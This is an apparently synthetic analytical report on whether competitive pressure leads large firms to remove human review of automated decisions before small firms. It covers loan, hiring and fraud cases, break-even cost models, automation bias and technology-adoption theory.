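# Does competitive pressure push large firms to remove human review before small ones?

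## What counts as human review, and what the question claims

Many firms now let software make decisions that employees used to make, such as whether to grant a loan, which job applicants to interview, whether a post stays online, and what price to sell a share at. These firms must also choose whether a person still checks each decision before it takes effect. Human review means a check by a person who can change or stop an individual automated decision. It requires wages and time, and it catches some mistakes. If rivals are cheaper or faster without it, a firm has a reason to drop it, and a large firm may have more to save because it makes more decisions. Whether firms behave this way is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as review.

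### One loan application under four arrangements

Suppose a woman on parental leave applies to a bank for a car loan. Her income has dropped for the year, and the bank's scoring system doesn't consider the reason, so it gives her a low score. What happens next depends on where in the process the bank uses human reviewers.

Under pre-decision review, a loan officer opens every file before the bank answers. The officer sees the low score and the leave, and can approve the loan anyway.

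Under exception review, staff open only the files that the system or a rule flags. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a study of German lending by the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, describes a common traffic-light version. Green means approval, red means rejection, and yellow sends the file to a risk analyst, who makes the final decision. Front-desk staff can see the score but have no authority when the signal is green or red. An applicant therefore gets human review only if her score falls in the yellow band. One adviser told HIIG that he had not expected to be able to offer a mortgage to parents on leave until a caseworker told him to process their application manually.

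With after-the-fact audit, the bank refuses her at once, and staff later check a sample of refusals or review those that customers appeal. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives an example of the appeal route in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026): an algorithm sets credit limits in real time, and nobody looks at the individual case unless the customer challenges the result. Our applicant may eventually get her loan, but perhaps too late to buy the car.

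If the bank does not review individual cases, the refusal stands. Managers may still watch default rates and adjust the model, but nobody looks at her file.

A decision is automatic if it takes effect with no human review of the individual case. A bank can therefore be partly automatic, since under exception review a person checks only the yellow cases. Removal is a matter of degree, and the most useful single measure is probably the share of a firm's decisions that take effect automatically. The ICO's legal test is similar, in that a person must review every case and be able to change the decision before the firm applies it. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked.

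### Reviewers who cannot change the outcome

The harder cases are those where a person signs off every decision but lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome. This is nominal review, and a firm can drift into it without deciding to remove anyone.

Recruitment in the UK is a well-documented example. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on the regulator's conversations with more than 30 employers about their hiring software between March 2025 and January 2026. Its chapter *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions. Most of the employers thought of the tools as decision support, because a hiring manager looked at the software's scores and then chose. In the chapter's case study, a manager is trained to review every candidate, but reads the "green" candidates properly, reads some of the "amber"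 ones, and glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. Although the same person clicked the button for the green and red candidates, only the green ones have had human review.

The employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding cannot be used to estimate a rate for the whole economy. It does show that a firm's own description of its process is weak evidence. Firms also had a legal motive to overstate human review. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, until 5 February 2026 UK law largely prohibited significant decisions made solely by machine, with narrow exceptions. European regulators had already warned that a firm cannot escape the rules by fabricating human involvement, in guidelines quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD.

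Part of the explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without examining it and to discount evidence against it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment that is closer to lending, in which 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants. Some worked alone, some with a model that ignored gender and nationality, and some with a model that used both. The professionals were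 as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one.

Reviewers may also fail where they would be most useful. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) reports an experiment in which people monitoring recommendations were less likely to adjust those with large errors than those with small ones. When they did adjust a recommendation with a large error, they tended to change it less.

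Human review can still be useful despite these findings. Gaudeul and colleagues also found that professionals overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences, which is a fault, but they were hardly passive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result, so whether a given reviewer is nominal should be measured.

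Management practices alone can make human review nominal, without any psychological cause. Australia's Robodebt scheme issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, and staff were formally responsible for checking them. According to the EDPS, performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many employees approved notices without proper review. In Polish job centres, advisers could override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but they were overworked, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Both cases involved public bodies with no competitors. A private firm under pressure to cut costs could set the same targets, and the first visible effect of competition might then be less time spent on each file by the same number of reviewers.

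An outside supplier can also make a firm's decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered a credit score that the German agency SCHUFA sold to lenders. SCHUFA argued that its customers made the decisions. The referring court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse in almost all cases, and the CJEU held that producing the score was itself the decision wherever the lender draws strongly on it. This matters for comparisons by firm size because a small lender that buys its scores may have given up real review even though it still employs a loan officer and owns no decision software.

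High volume makes the problem worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes checking each case as the strongest and slowest form of control, and one that decays into rubber-stamping when throughput is high. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use "oversight saturation" for the point at which a system acts faster than its reviewers can scrutinise it. They recommend tracking the time spent on each case, the share of decisions that reviewers override, and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. The last measure is the most informative, because a low override rate could mean either that reviewers aren't paying attention or that the system is nearly always right.

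### Three claims in one question

This report's question combines three claims. The size claim is that larger firms remove human review earlier than smaller ones. The competition claim is that firms facing more competitive pressure remove it earlier. The combined claim is that competitive pressure speeds up removal more at large firms than at small ones.

The combined claim does not follow from the other two, as the invented numbers in the table show. Each number is the years from when a usable automated tool goes on sale to when a firm stops reviewing every case.

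| | Weak competitive pressure | Strong competitive pressure | Years saved by pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Small firm | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The large firm removes human review first in both columns, so the size claim is true. Both firms remove it sooner under strong pressure, so the competition claim is also true. But the combined claim is false, because pressure makes the small firm act five years sooner and the large firm only one, which here narrows the gap between them from six years to two.

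These numbers may arise because the large firm is far above its break-even volume (the number of decisions a year beyond which removing review saves more than it costs), so removal saves it money whatever its rivals do. The small firm may be below that volume and remove review only when rivals force it to. The opposite could also be true, with large firms holding back out of caution until a competitor removes review.

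In symbols, let T be the delay in the table. The combined claim is that

T(large, weak) − T(large, strong) > T(small, weak) − T(small, strong).

Which firm responds more to pressure can depend on whether the change is measured in years or as a percentage. Suppose pressure cut the large firm's delay from four years to two and the small firm's from ten to six. The small firm's delay fell by more years (four against two), but the large firm's fell by a larger percentage (50% against 40%). Anyone testing the combined claim should choose the scale before looking at the results.

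### Measuring size and competitive pressure

Staff, assets and decision volume are all reasonable measures of a firm's size, but they can give very different results. Virtu Financial, a New York firm that trades by algorithm, had 148 employees when it listed on the stock market in 2015, according to Renaissance Capital, a research firm that follows new listings. Virtu Financial's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2015) gives an average of about 5.3 million trades a day over the 252 trading days of 2014. That is about 1.3 billion trades in the year, or nine million per employee. Virtu was a small business by headcount, yet few banks could have matched its decision volume. More recently, XTX Markets (2026), a London trading firm, reports trading over $250 billion a day with a staff of just over 250. In contrast, a lender that finances ships might hold billions in assets and make only a few hundred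 loan decisions a year.

Decision volume is the size measure closest to the economics, since the cost of reviewing cases rises with their number, but most surveys record staff numbers. Either measure has to be taken before a firm removes review, because the removal can change both. A firm that drops its reviewers ends up with fewer staff, and automation lets it handle more cases; the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) lists the ability of small firms to run larger operations among the benefits. Headcount measured after the change will therefore make firms that removed review look smaller than they were, while decision volume will make them look larger.

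Competitive pressure is the profit a firm stands to lose to cheaper or faster rivals. Nobody observes this directly, so researchers use stand-ins. The simplest is the number of rivals. Another is the entry of a new competitor, which is useful because it has a date. The most common measure of a whole market is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* defines as the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. Ten firms with 10% each score 10 × 10², or 1,000. Four firms score 2,500 if each has 25%, but 5,200 if one has 70% and the others have 10% each. A monopoly scores 10,000, and the Department treats any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

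A high HHI is usually taken as a sign of weak competition, but a concentrated market can still be competitive. XTX Markets says that competition among the top three firms in its line of European share trading grew significantly in 2025, partly because of rules that make firms compete for each order. XTX is a participant in this market, but its claim is plausible, because three firms bidding for every order can put more pressure on each other than thirty firms whose customers never compare prices.

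The index has two further defects when used to test the combined claim. First, it gives one number for the whole market, so it cannot show that a new rival threatens the small firms but not the market leader. Second, it rises when firms are large relative to their market, so large firms will tend to be in markets that score as uncompetitive. An analyst who compares large firms in concentrated markets with small firms in fragmented ones cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of competition.

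### What "before" means, and what firms are removing

"Before" can refer to the calendar date or to the accuracy of the system when the firm stops checking it. Suppose a large bank ends pre-decision review in 2022, when its model wrongly classifies 2% of applicants, and a small bank does so in 2025 with a model that gets 4% wrong. The large bank went first by date, but the small bank was less cautious because it ended review while its error rate was twice as high. Calendar dates reflect both a firm's willingness to do without review and its access to good software, which large firms may simply get sooner. Comparing firms at equal accuracy is more relevant for someone worried about reckless automation, but it is also much harder because firms seldom publish error rates.

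Buying an AI tool also doesn't show that a firm has stopped human review. The ICO points out that AI systems can support a decision, sort cases by urgency or make the decision themselves, so one bank may have an officer read every file while another with the same software has nobody read them. Firms can also remove review without AI. HIIG found that the systems used in German credit checks are mostly fixed if-then rules, which reject the red cases without machine learning. A survey showing that large firms use more AI than small ones is therefore at best indirect evidence that large firms remove human review first.

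### Evidence that would settle each claim

To settle whether large firms remove human review before small ones, researchers would need dated records of the share of decisions made automatically at firms of different sizes, with size measured beforehand. The records should cover the same kind of decision in the same market, because a small bank that lends mostly to local businesses gets applications that are harder to judge than those at a large bank selling car loans. Researchers would also need planted errors or records of overrides to distinguish reviewers who check decisions from those who review in name only. If small firms reached a given share of automatic decisions first, the claim would be false for that market.

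Testing whether competition leads firms to remove human review requires a change in competitive pressure that the firms did not cause. Comparing markets that have many competitors with markets that have few is not enough, because automation lowers barriers to entry, as the ICO notes, and so may itself have attracted the competitors. Better evidence would come from a competitor that enters some regions and not others for reasons unrelated to how incumbents handle cases there, with records of how incumbents in both sets of regions handled cases before and after the entry.

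Testing the combined claim requires all of this at once, with enough large and small firms on each side of the change to compare their responses. The study must also begin before large firms have removed most of their review. A large firm that already decides 98% of its cases automatically has almost no review left to remove, so it will barely react to a new rival, however strong the pressure. A study that begins at that point would find small firms responding more, but could not show whether large firms had responded to competition earlier or had removed review without it.

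## How decision volume affects the cost of keeping human review

The economic case for expecting large firms to remove human review first is that review costs money on every decision, while much of the cost of doing without it is fixed. A large firm can spread that fixed cost over more decisions. If the whole cost of doing without review rose in proportion to the number of decisions, size should make no difference.

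### The break-even rule

Take a firm whose software makes N decisions of one kind a year, and whose staff check every one before it takes effect. Whether the firm gains by ending that check depends on five other quantities:

- c, the cost of reviewing one decision (mostly wages, plus any customers lost to faster rivals)
- q, the share of the software's decisions that are wrong
- d, the share of those errors that the reviewer catches
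- L, the firm's loss from each uncaught error
- F, the yearly fixed cost of running safely without review

Reviewing a decision costs c and prevents an average loss of qdL. A firm that removes review therefore saves c − qdL on each decision, but has to pay F. Removal pays when

N(c − qdL) > F,

and the break-even volume is F ÷ (c − qdL).

Suppose, for illustration, that a review costs $4, the software is wrong 2% of the time, the reviewer catches 60% of the errors, an uncaught error costs $150, and F is $500,000 a year. Each review then prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.6 × $150 = $1.80, so removing it saves $2.20 a decision. The break-even volume is $500,000 ÷ $2.20, or about 227,000 decisions a year. A firm that makes 2 million decisions a year would save $4.4 million, or $3.9 million after paying F. A firm that makes 50,000 would save only $110,000, which is less than F, so it keeps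 review.

Even a perfect reviewer would prevent only $3 of loss for each $4 the small firm spends on review. The firm keeps human review because the alternative costs even more, not because it is more careful than a large firm.

If an uncaught error costs more than about $333, a review costs less than the loss it prevents (c < qdL), so no volume justifies removing review. At $400, for example, each $4 review prevents $4.80 of loss. The firm with 2 million decisions would then lose $1.6 million a year by removing review, on top of F, and the small firm would lose $40,000. The claim that large firms remove review first can therefore hold only for decisions where errors cost little relative to review.

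Without F, the rule is old. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the standard cost-loss model to the choice between reviewing an answer and releasing it, and cites studies of the model from 1977 onwards. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a version for single cases, in which review is worthwhile if the probability that the software is right is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the chance that an error remains after review. In the example, r is 0.8% and c/L is 2.7%, so the threshold is about 96.5%. The software is right 98% of the time, so review costs more than it saves. The condition does not include volume, so a firm's size matters only through F, unless size also changes one of the other quantities.

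The reviewer's catch rate, d, is probably the hardest of these to know. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, treats it as something to measure or state openly as an assumption. It cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. One possible reason is that reviewers also overturn correct decisions. If they wrongly changed 1% of the correct ones, at $150 each, these errors would cost about $1.47 per decision, and the break-even volume would fall to about 136,000. Under purely nominal review, d is zero, and the break-even volume is 125,000 if the sign-off still costs $4. Firms whose review has already become nominal thus have the most to gain from dropping it.

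### Why much of the cost is fixed

A firm that stops checking individual cases needs other safeguards. Lonkar lists a staged release, continuous monitoring, a way to restore the previous version, a kill switch, and new tests whenever the model or its settings change. A firm making 50,000 decisions needs roughly the same safeguards as one making 2 million.

A firm also needs evidence that the software is accurate enough. If it checks n outputs and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/n. In an example from Lijo's *Counting the Bandages* (2026), checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To establish that the rate is that low, a firm has to audit 352 drafts and find no errors.

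Showing that an error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 audits that find no errors, whatever the firm's decision volume, but firms with fewer decisions take longer to accumulate that many cases. The firm with 2 million decisions a year has enough in half a day, the firm with 50,000 needs three weeks, and a ship-finance lender with 500 would need six years. At $4 each, the audits cost only $12,000, so for a very small firm the wait may be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

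Evidence also goes out of date, so this cost recurs. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) simulated a fraud department that acts automatically only where recent random audits show a low enough error rate. On three sets of historical transactions, the method automated 84%, 67% and 81% of cases, but staff still reviewed 24%, 46% and 43% of all cases because the audits included some of the automatic decisions. For online payments, auditing 10% of cases produced the smallest workload. Auditing 5% gave the department too little evidence to automate more, and auditing 30% used up much of the time that automation had saved.

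Deng then allowed for changes in fraud patterns. When the department assumed that the risk could rise by 2.5% of the permitted limit each day, automation of online payments fell from 84% to 5%. A firm can offset this by collecting audits faster, but only if it has enough cases. A small firm has to pool audits from a longer period to get the same number, so its evidence is older.

### Vendor tools and the size gap

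A supplier can pay for most of the testing and monitoring once and sell the result to many firms. Suppose a vendor's tool cuts F to $20,000 for a fee of $0.50 a decision. The fee reduces the saving from removing review to $1.70 a decision, but the lower F reduces the break-even volume to about 11,800 decisions. The firm with 50,000 decisions now removes review because doing so saves it $65,000 a year. The firm with 2 million keeps its own system because the fee would cost it $1 million a year. With these numbers, building a system is cheaper than buying one for firms with more than 960,000 decisions.

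Small firms that use the same vendor in effect pool their volume. If the vendor spends $500,000 a year on safeguards, its fees cover that cost once it handles a million decisions a year, which would take twenty customers of this size.

The table shows how the break-even volume changes as the software improves, with the other figures held constant.

| Software's error rate | Break-even volume with own system | Break-even volume with vendor tool |
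|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | None | None |
| 4% | 1,250,000 | None |
| 3% | 385,000 | 25,000 |
| 2% | 227,000 | 11,800 |
| 1% | 161,000 | 7,700 |
| 0% | 125,000 | 5,700 |

If a large firm and a small one get better software at the same pace, the large one removes human review first and at a higher error rate, even though the managers of both apply the same rule. The firm with 2 million decisions removes review once the error rate drops below about 4.2%. The firm with 50,000 removes it at about 3.4% if it uses the vendor's tool. Without the tool it never does, because even perfect software leaves the break-even volume at 125,000 decisions.

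How long the gap between large and small firms lasts depends mostly on how soon vendors follow the first in-house systems with tools of their own. If a vendor has a tool ready from the start, there may be almost no gap to observe.

The small firm still has to know how well the tool works on its own cases. Lonkar recommends testing a system separately on institutions and document templates it has not seen before, because results on familiar ones can overstate its accuracy. If the tool in the example were wrong on 4% of the small firm's cases instead of 2%, the fee and the extra errors would together cost more than the reviewers, so the firm should keep the reviewers at any volume. This could well happen to small lenders and other firms with unusual customers.

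### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

Instead of reviewing every decision or none, a firm can use exception review, in which people check only the cases the software flags as doubtful. Suppose the software flags a fifth of cases, and it is wrong on 8% of those and 0.5% of the rest, so its average error rate is still 2%. Each review costs $4 and prevents an average loss of $7.20 in a doubtful case but only $0.45 in any other. Compared with reviewing everything, reviewing only the doubtful fifth saves an average of $2.84 per decision, while removing review altogether saves $2.20. The break-even volume falls to about 176,000 decisions.

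*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves a general version of this result. A firm with limited reviewer time does best by starting with the cases where review saves the most, so each additional review saves less.

Decision volume affects only whether the safeguards are worth paying for, not which cases to review. Large and small firms that use the same software on similar cases should therefore end up with about the same share of automatic decisions, even if the large firms get there years earlier.

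Exception review works only if the software's stated confidence helps predict whether its output is right. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran four AI models on six kinds of document work in financial services, such as extracting a fund's terms and reconciling account balances, and calculated what share of the output a person would have to check to keep the remaining errors to 1%. A plain tool that stated no confidence required 100% review, since a reviewer had no basis for skipping anything. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share fell to about 49%. With a second pass in which the tool checked its own work, the share fell to 44%, but the work took 2.3 times as long as with the plain tool.

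At $4 a review, reviewing 49% of decisions instead of all of them would save the firm with 2 million decisions about $4.1 million a year, and the firm with 50,000 about $102,000. These savings don't account for the cost of the extra errors or the safeguards.

The 49% figure is encouraging but not very reliable. Ahuja set the confidence cut-off on half of the cases and applied it to the other half, which is the right kind of test, but the remaining errors exceeded 1% in 3 of 20 set-ups, and in 4 of 20 with the self-checking pass. Four of the six tasks used synthetic documents, which are cleaner than real ones. On summaries of real company filings, the models' stated confidence was nearly useless, scoring 0.52 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. The shares are also calculated rather than observed, and actual reviewers would miss some of the errors in the cases they opened.

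Still, Deng used a quite different method on fraud data and also found that a quarter to a half of cases needed a person. For now, partial removal of human review looks more realistic than full removal in this kind of work.

### Sudden and gradual removal

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to AI and check the result, or give it to AI without checking. For any given amount of checking, the worker's payoff is a straight-line function of the share of tasks given to AI, so it is highest when the worker delegates everything or nothing. A small change in the inputs, such as the worker's skill, can reverse the slope of that line and switch the worker from one extreme to the other. Two workers of almost equal skill can therefore work in completely different ways. A worker who is poor at spotting the AI's errors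 may find that no amount of checking is worth the effort, and delegate without checking.

The break-even rule is also linear. If every case is alike, each decision exempted from review saves the same $2.20, so a firm that gains by exempting some decisions gains most by exempting them all. Its managers may review every case one year and none the next because the error rate fell slightly or a vendor cut its price.

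The jumps get smaller under more realistic assumptions. Huang and colleagues show that a worker may delegate only part of the work if delegation becomes steadily more costly as the worker does more of it. Differences between cases have a similar effect in a firm, because the firm stops reviewing the easiest cases first. The amount of checking per case can also shrink gradually. In a theoretical model by Lijo, a worker who needs five minutes on average to find an error spends about 11.5 minutes less on checking each time the error rate falls tenfold, until checking stops. Up to that point, the share of work that goes out with an error stays the same, because the worker checks less as the software improves.

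Lijo also ran an experiment with an AI model as the reviewer. The prompt stated the error rate of the drafts, the cost of looking up a figure and the cost of missing an error. Checking every figure was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. At a stated rate of 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three-quarters of cases, and at 10% or more it always checked everything. It seldom checked only some of the figures, even though a single look-up caught about a third of the errors. When the stated rate was 3% but the true rate was 30%, the reviewer mostly skipped checking, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. This is weak evidence about human reviewers, but a firm that relies on a vendor's overstated accuracy could make the same mistake across thousands of decisions.

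Staff may also check less before managers make any decision about review. Huang and colleagues model a worker's choice, not a firm's, and a worker usually loses less from an error than the employer does. In their model, better AI can lower the quality of the work because workers who are weak at checking delegate more of it.

Heavy workloads also push firms towards less human review. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models review as a queue for scarce human attention. As the queue grows, time spent on one case delays all the others, so it is rational for reviewers to check fewer cases and spend less effort on those they do check. Waiting time rises with u/(1 − u), where u is the share of reviewing capacity in use. This factor is 4 when reviewers are busy 80% of the time and 19 at 95%. If a firm's volume grows faster than its review team, its human review can gradually become nominal.

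In the same model, scale can also make human review more efficient, which gives large firms a reason to keep it. If a firm doubles both its volume and its reviewing capacity, the average wait for review halves while reviewers stay as busy as before. Large firms may also be able to train specialist reviewers. If these advantages cut the large firm's review cost from $4 to $2, removing review would save only $0.20 a decision, or $400,000 a year. This is less than F, so the firm would keep its reviewers. The size claim therefore holds only if large firms' scale advantage in automation is greater than their scale advantage in review.

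### If checking becomes relatively more expensive

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI improves, the cost of automating tasks will fall faster than the cost of checking the results. In their model, the cost of automation falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking is the checker's wage times the time it takes for a mistake to show, divided by the checker's experience. Computing power can keep growing, but people's time and experience are limited, so more and more tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to check. They add that automation removes the junior work through which people learn to check well.

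In the break-even rule, F and q fall while c rises or d falls, and each change lowers the break-even volume. For instance, if a review cost $6 instead of $4, the break-even volume would fall from 227,000 to 119,000. As the break-even volume fell, removal would spread from large firms to smaller ones.

This argument is theoretical. The gap between the two costs comes from assumptions, and Catalini and colleagues do not measure either cost. They also describe tools that would make checking cheaper, for example by presenting a system's behaviour in a form that an expert can judge quickly. A modest improvement in checking can matter as much as a large improvement in automation. In the example, halving the cost of review to $2 would raise the break-even volume to 2.5 million, so even the firm with 2 million decisions would keep its reviewers.

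A firm might instead use a second AI system to check the first. This is cheap, but the decision is still automatic. Catalini and colleagues also warn that similar systems miss the same kinds of errors, so the second system's reports may look reassuring even when the first is wrong.

The paper also gives a reason for large firms to check more. A firm that runs more AI agents can lose more from unchecked ones, so the optimal amount to spend on verification rises with scale, provided that the firm bears some of the loss. This is compatible with the size claim, because a large firm can spend far more in total than a small one on tests and monitoring while its staff review a smaller share of the decisions.

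### Faults that hit every decision at once

A bad software update can affect every decision until someone notices, so large firms have more decisions at stake. But if the loss is proportional to volume, the savings from removing review grow just as fast, so the larger loss is not a reason for large firms to remove review more slowly than small ones.

Suppose that there is a 1% chance each year of a fault that costs the firm $30 on every decision it makes that year, and that human reviewers would have stopped it. The expected loss is $0.30 per decision at any volume, and the rule becomes

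N(c − qdL − $0.30) > F.

The saving from removing review falls to $1.90 a decision and the break-even volume rises to about 263,000, but the rule keeps the same form. The large firm could lose $60 million and the small firm $1.5 million. On average, the large firm still gains $3.3 million a year by removing review.

A loss that bankrupts the firm also costs its owners the firm's future profits. Suppose the large firm has $40 million of capital, and its future profits are worth another $460 million to its owners. A $60 million loss would bankrupt the firm and cost the owners $500 million. A 1% annual chance of that costs them $5 million a year on average, which is more than the $3.9 million they would gain from removing review, so they should keep review. A competitor with the same volume and $100 million of capital would survive the loss, so it would remove review.

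The danger of a loss depends on its size relative to the firm's capital. If capital and future profits both grow in proportion to volume, a firm forty times smaller faces the same risk relative to its size, and whether to keep human review again depends on the cost per decision. Firms that make many decisions on little capital and have large future profits to lose have the most reason for caution. Volume alone is a poor guide to the danger, although a software fault nearly bankrupted the high-volume trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

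Reviewing every case is also an expensive way to detect a common fault. Staff who check 20 random decisions a day have about one chance in a million of missing, on a given day, a fault that makes half of all decisions wrong. At $4 each, these checks cost about $29,000 a year at any decision volume, so they are part of F. Such after-the-fact audits are enough when the firm can reverse that day's decisions. They don't help when the harm is permanent or happens within minutes, so the case for pre-decision review or an automatic limit on losses is much stronger in those situations.

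Errors can also spread from one decision to the next, as when software relies on its own earlier output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* models this by assuming that an unreviewed action does more harm as the share of unreviewed actions rises. Reviewing only some actions can then be the best policy even if all the cases look alike, because the last remaining reviews interrupt the longest chains of errors. In an example where the basic harm per action is a third of the cost of review, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. If errors did not spread, the best policy would be to review none. The numbers are assumed, but the example shows why a firm that is right to remove most of its review may still need to keep some.

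If forty firms with 50,000 decisions each use the same vendor tool, a single fault affects 2 million decisions, just as it would at the large firm. But each firm has a reason to consider only its own savings and its own possible loss of $1.5 million, so it may remove review even though customers it refuses because of the fault will probably be refused by the other thirty-nine as well.

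## How competition affects the decision to keep human review

The $4 cost of a review in the example so far includes only wages, not any customers lost to faster rivals. Counting those losses makes review more expensive. Whether this affects large firms more than small ones depends on how close each already is to removing review.

### Customers who leave for a faster rival

Suppose that a share v of customers leave for a faster rival because review delays the decision, and that each customer is worth a profit margin of m. If c now covers wages alone, removing review pays when

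N(c + mv − qdL) > F.

With m = $100 and v = 1%, rivals add $1 to the cost of each review. Removing review then saves $3.20 a decision instead of $2.20, and the break-even volume falls from about 227,000 decisions a year to about 156,000. The table shows what three firms would gain or lose each year by removing review.

| Decisions a year | Without faster rivals | With faster rivals |
|---|---|---|
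| 50,000 | −$390,000 | −$340,000 |
| 200,000 | −$60,000 | +$140,000 |
| 2,000,000 | +$3,900,000 | +$5,900,000 |

Only the firm with 200,000 decisions changes its policy. The largest firm had already removed review, and the smallest would do so only if 7.8% of its customers were leaving. In this model, competition changes the policy of firms near the break-even volume, which need not be the largest firms, so the combined claim can be false even though the other two hold.

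Which firms are near the break-even volume for removing review depends on the software's error rate. At an error rate of 4.5%, no firm would remove review if it had no rivals. With rivals, the break-even volume is about 526,000, and only the largest firm removes review. Competition therefore affects the largest firm most at this error rate, but as the software improves, the effect of competition shifts to smaller firms.

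The rule can also be solved for the error rate at which a firm stops reviewing, which is

(c + mv − F/N) ÷ dL.

The $1 of pressure raises the error rate at which a firm stops human review by mv ÷ dL, or about 1.1 percentage points, whatever the firm's volume. The firm with 2 million decisions stops review at 5.3% instead of 4.2%, and the firm with 200,000 stops at 2.8% instead of 1.7%. If the software's error rate halves every two years, pressure brings removal forward by about 8 months at the larger firm and 18 months at the smaller one, because the error rate falls more slowly, in percentage points, once it is low. The combined claim is therefore false if both firms face equal pressure. It would be true only if the larger firm lost more than 2.5% of its customers to delay while the smaller one lost 1%. That is possible, since a large bank's customers often buy standard products that they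 can compare online.

More rivals can either increase or reduce the pressure on a firm. They make it easier for customers to leave, which raises v, but they also push down prices, which lowers m. For example, a firm with few rivals that loses 1% of its customers at a margin of $100 loses $1 per decision, while a firm with many rivals that loses 3% at a margin of $20 loses $0.60.

Competitive pressure also ends review of some cases sooner than others. In the earlier example of exception review, checking a doubtful case prevents an average loss of $7.20, so it is still worth the new cost of $5. The firm would stop reviewing these cases only if v rose above 3.2%. We should therefore expect competition to push firms from pre-decision review to exception review well before it pushes them to remove review entirely.

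### Market power and the cost of switching

Economists have long disagreed about whether firms with market power adopt new technology sooner. One view, usually traced to Joseph Schumpeter's work in the 1940s, is that large firms with market power innovate first because they have the profits to pay for it and the sales to spread the cost over. In the break-even rule, spreading the cost means a lower fixed cost per decision, F/N.

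Arrow (1962) came to the opposite conclusion in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. Holmes, Levine and Schmitz (2012), in *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions*, summarise his argument that a monopoly is less willing to pay a fixed cost to adopt a new technology because it sells less than a competitive industry would. An incumbent's profits from a new technology also partly replace profits it already earns. If new software raises its profit from $10 million to $12 million, it gains $2 million, while an entrant that captured the same market would gain the whole $12 million.

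How Arrow's argument applies to human review depends on who supplies the software. A monopolist whose high prices hold its volume at 200,000 decisions, for example, would fall short of the 227,000 it needs to justify building its own system. At competitive prices the same market might produce 300,000 decisions, which is enough for one system, but three rivals sharing them equally would have 100,000 each, and none could justify building its own. Each could still justify buying a tool from a vendor that sells to all three, because the tool's break-even volume is about 11,800 decisions. Splitting a market among more firms can therefore delay the removal of review if firms build their own systems, but it need not if they buy them.

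Holmes and colleagues offer another reason for monopolies to be slow to adopt new technology. Firms often have to cut output while they install it, and each lost sale costs more when margins are high. If a faulty launch cost the firm with 2 million decisions one week of sales at a margin of $100, it would lose about $3.8 million, nearly as much as it gains from removing review in a year. At a margin of $20, it would lose less than $800,000. Competition that has already lowered margins therefore reduces the loss from a failed switch.

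### The fear of being second

The best time for a firm to remove review may also depend on when its rival does so. Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, modelled two identical firms deciding when to adopt a cost-saving technology. Adopting early takes profit from the rival, but waiting makes installation cheaper.

To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose two firms each earn $1 million a year while both keep human review. If only one removes it, that firm earns $1.8 million a year and its rival earns $0.8 million. If both remove it, each earns $1.2 million. The one-off cost of removing review starts at $10 million and falls by about 18% a year, and the interest rate is 5%.

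In Reinganum's model, firms commit at the start to the dates when they will switch. The first to switch gains $0.8 million a year, so it should switch once waiting another year would save less than that, which happens after about 5.7 years. The second gains only $0.4 million a year and waits until about 9.2 years. The first firm earns more even though the two are identical. In *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology* (1981), Reinganum showed that identical firms still adopt one after another when there are many of them. The order in which firms remove human review therefore does not prove that the early firms differed from the late ones in size or in anything else.

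*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) drops the assumption that firms can commit to a switching date. Each firm would like to be first at 5.7 years. But if one plans to switch then, the other gains by switching slightly earlier, and the first can respond by moving earlier still. This continues until switching early costs so much that going first is no better than going second. With the numbers above, the first switch happens after about 1.4 years, while the second still happens at 9.2.

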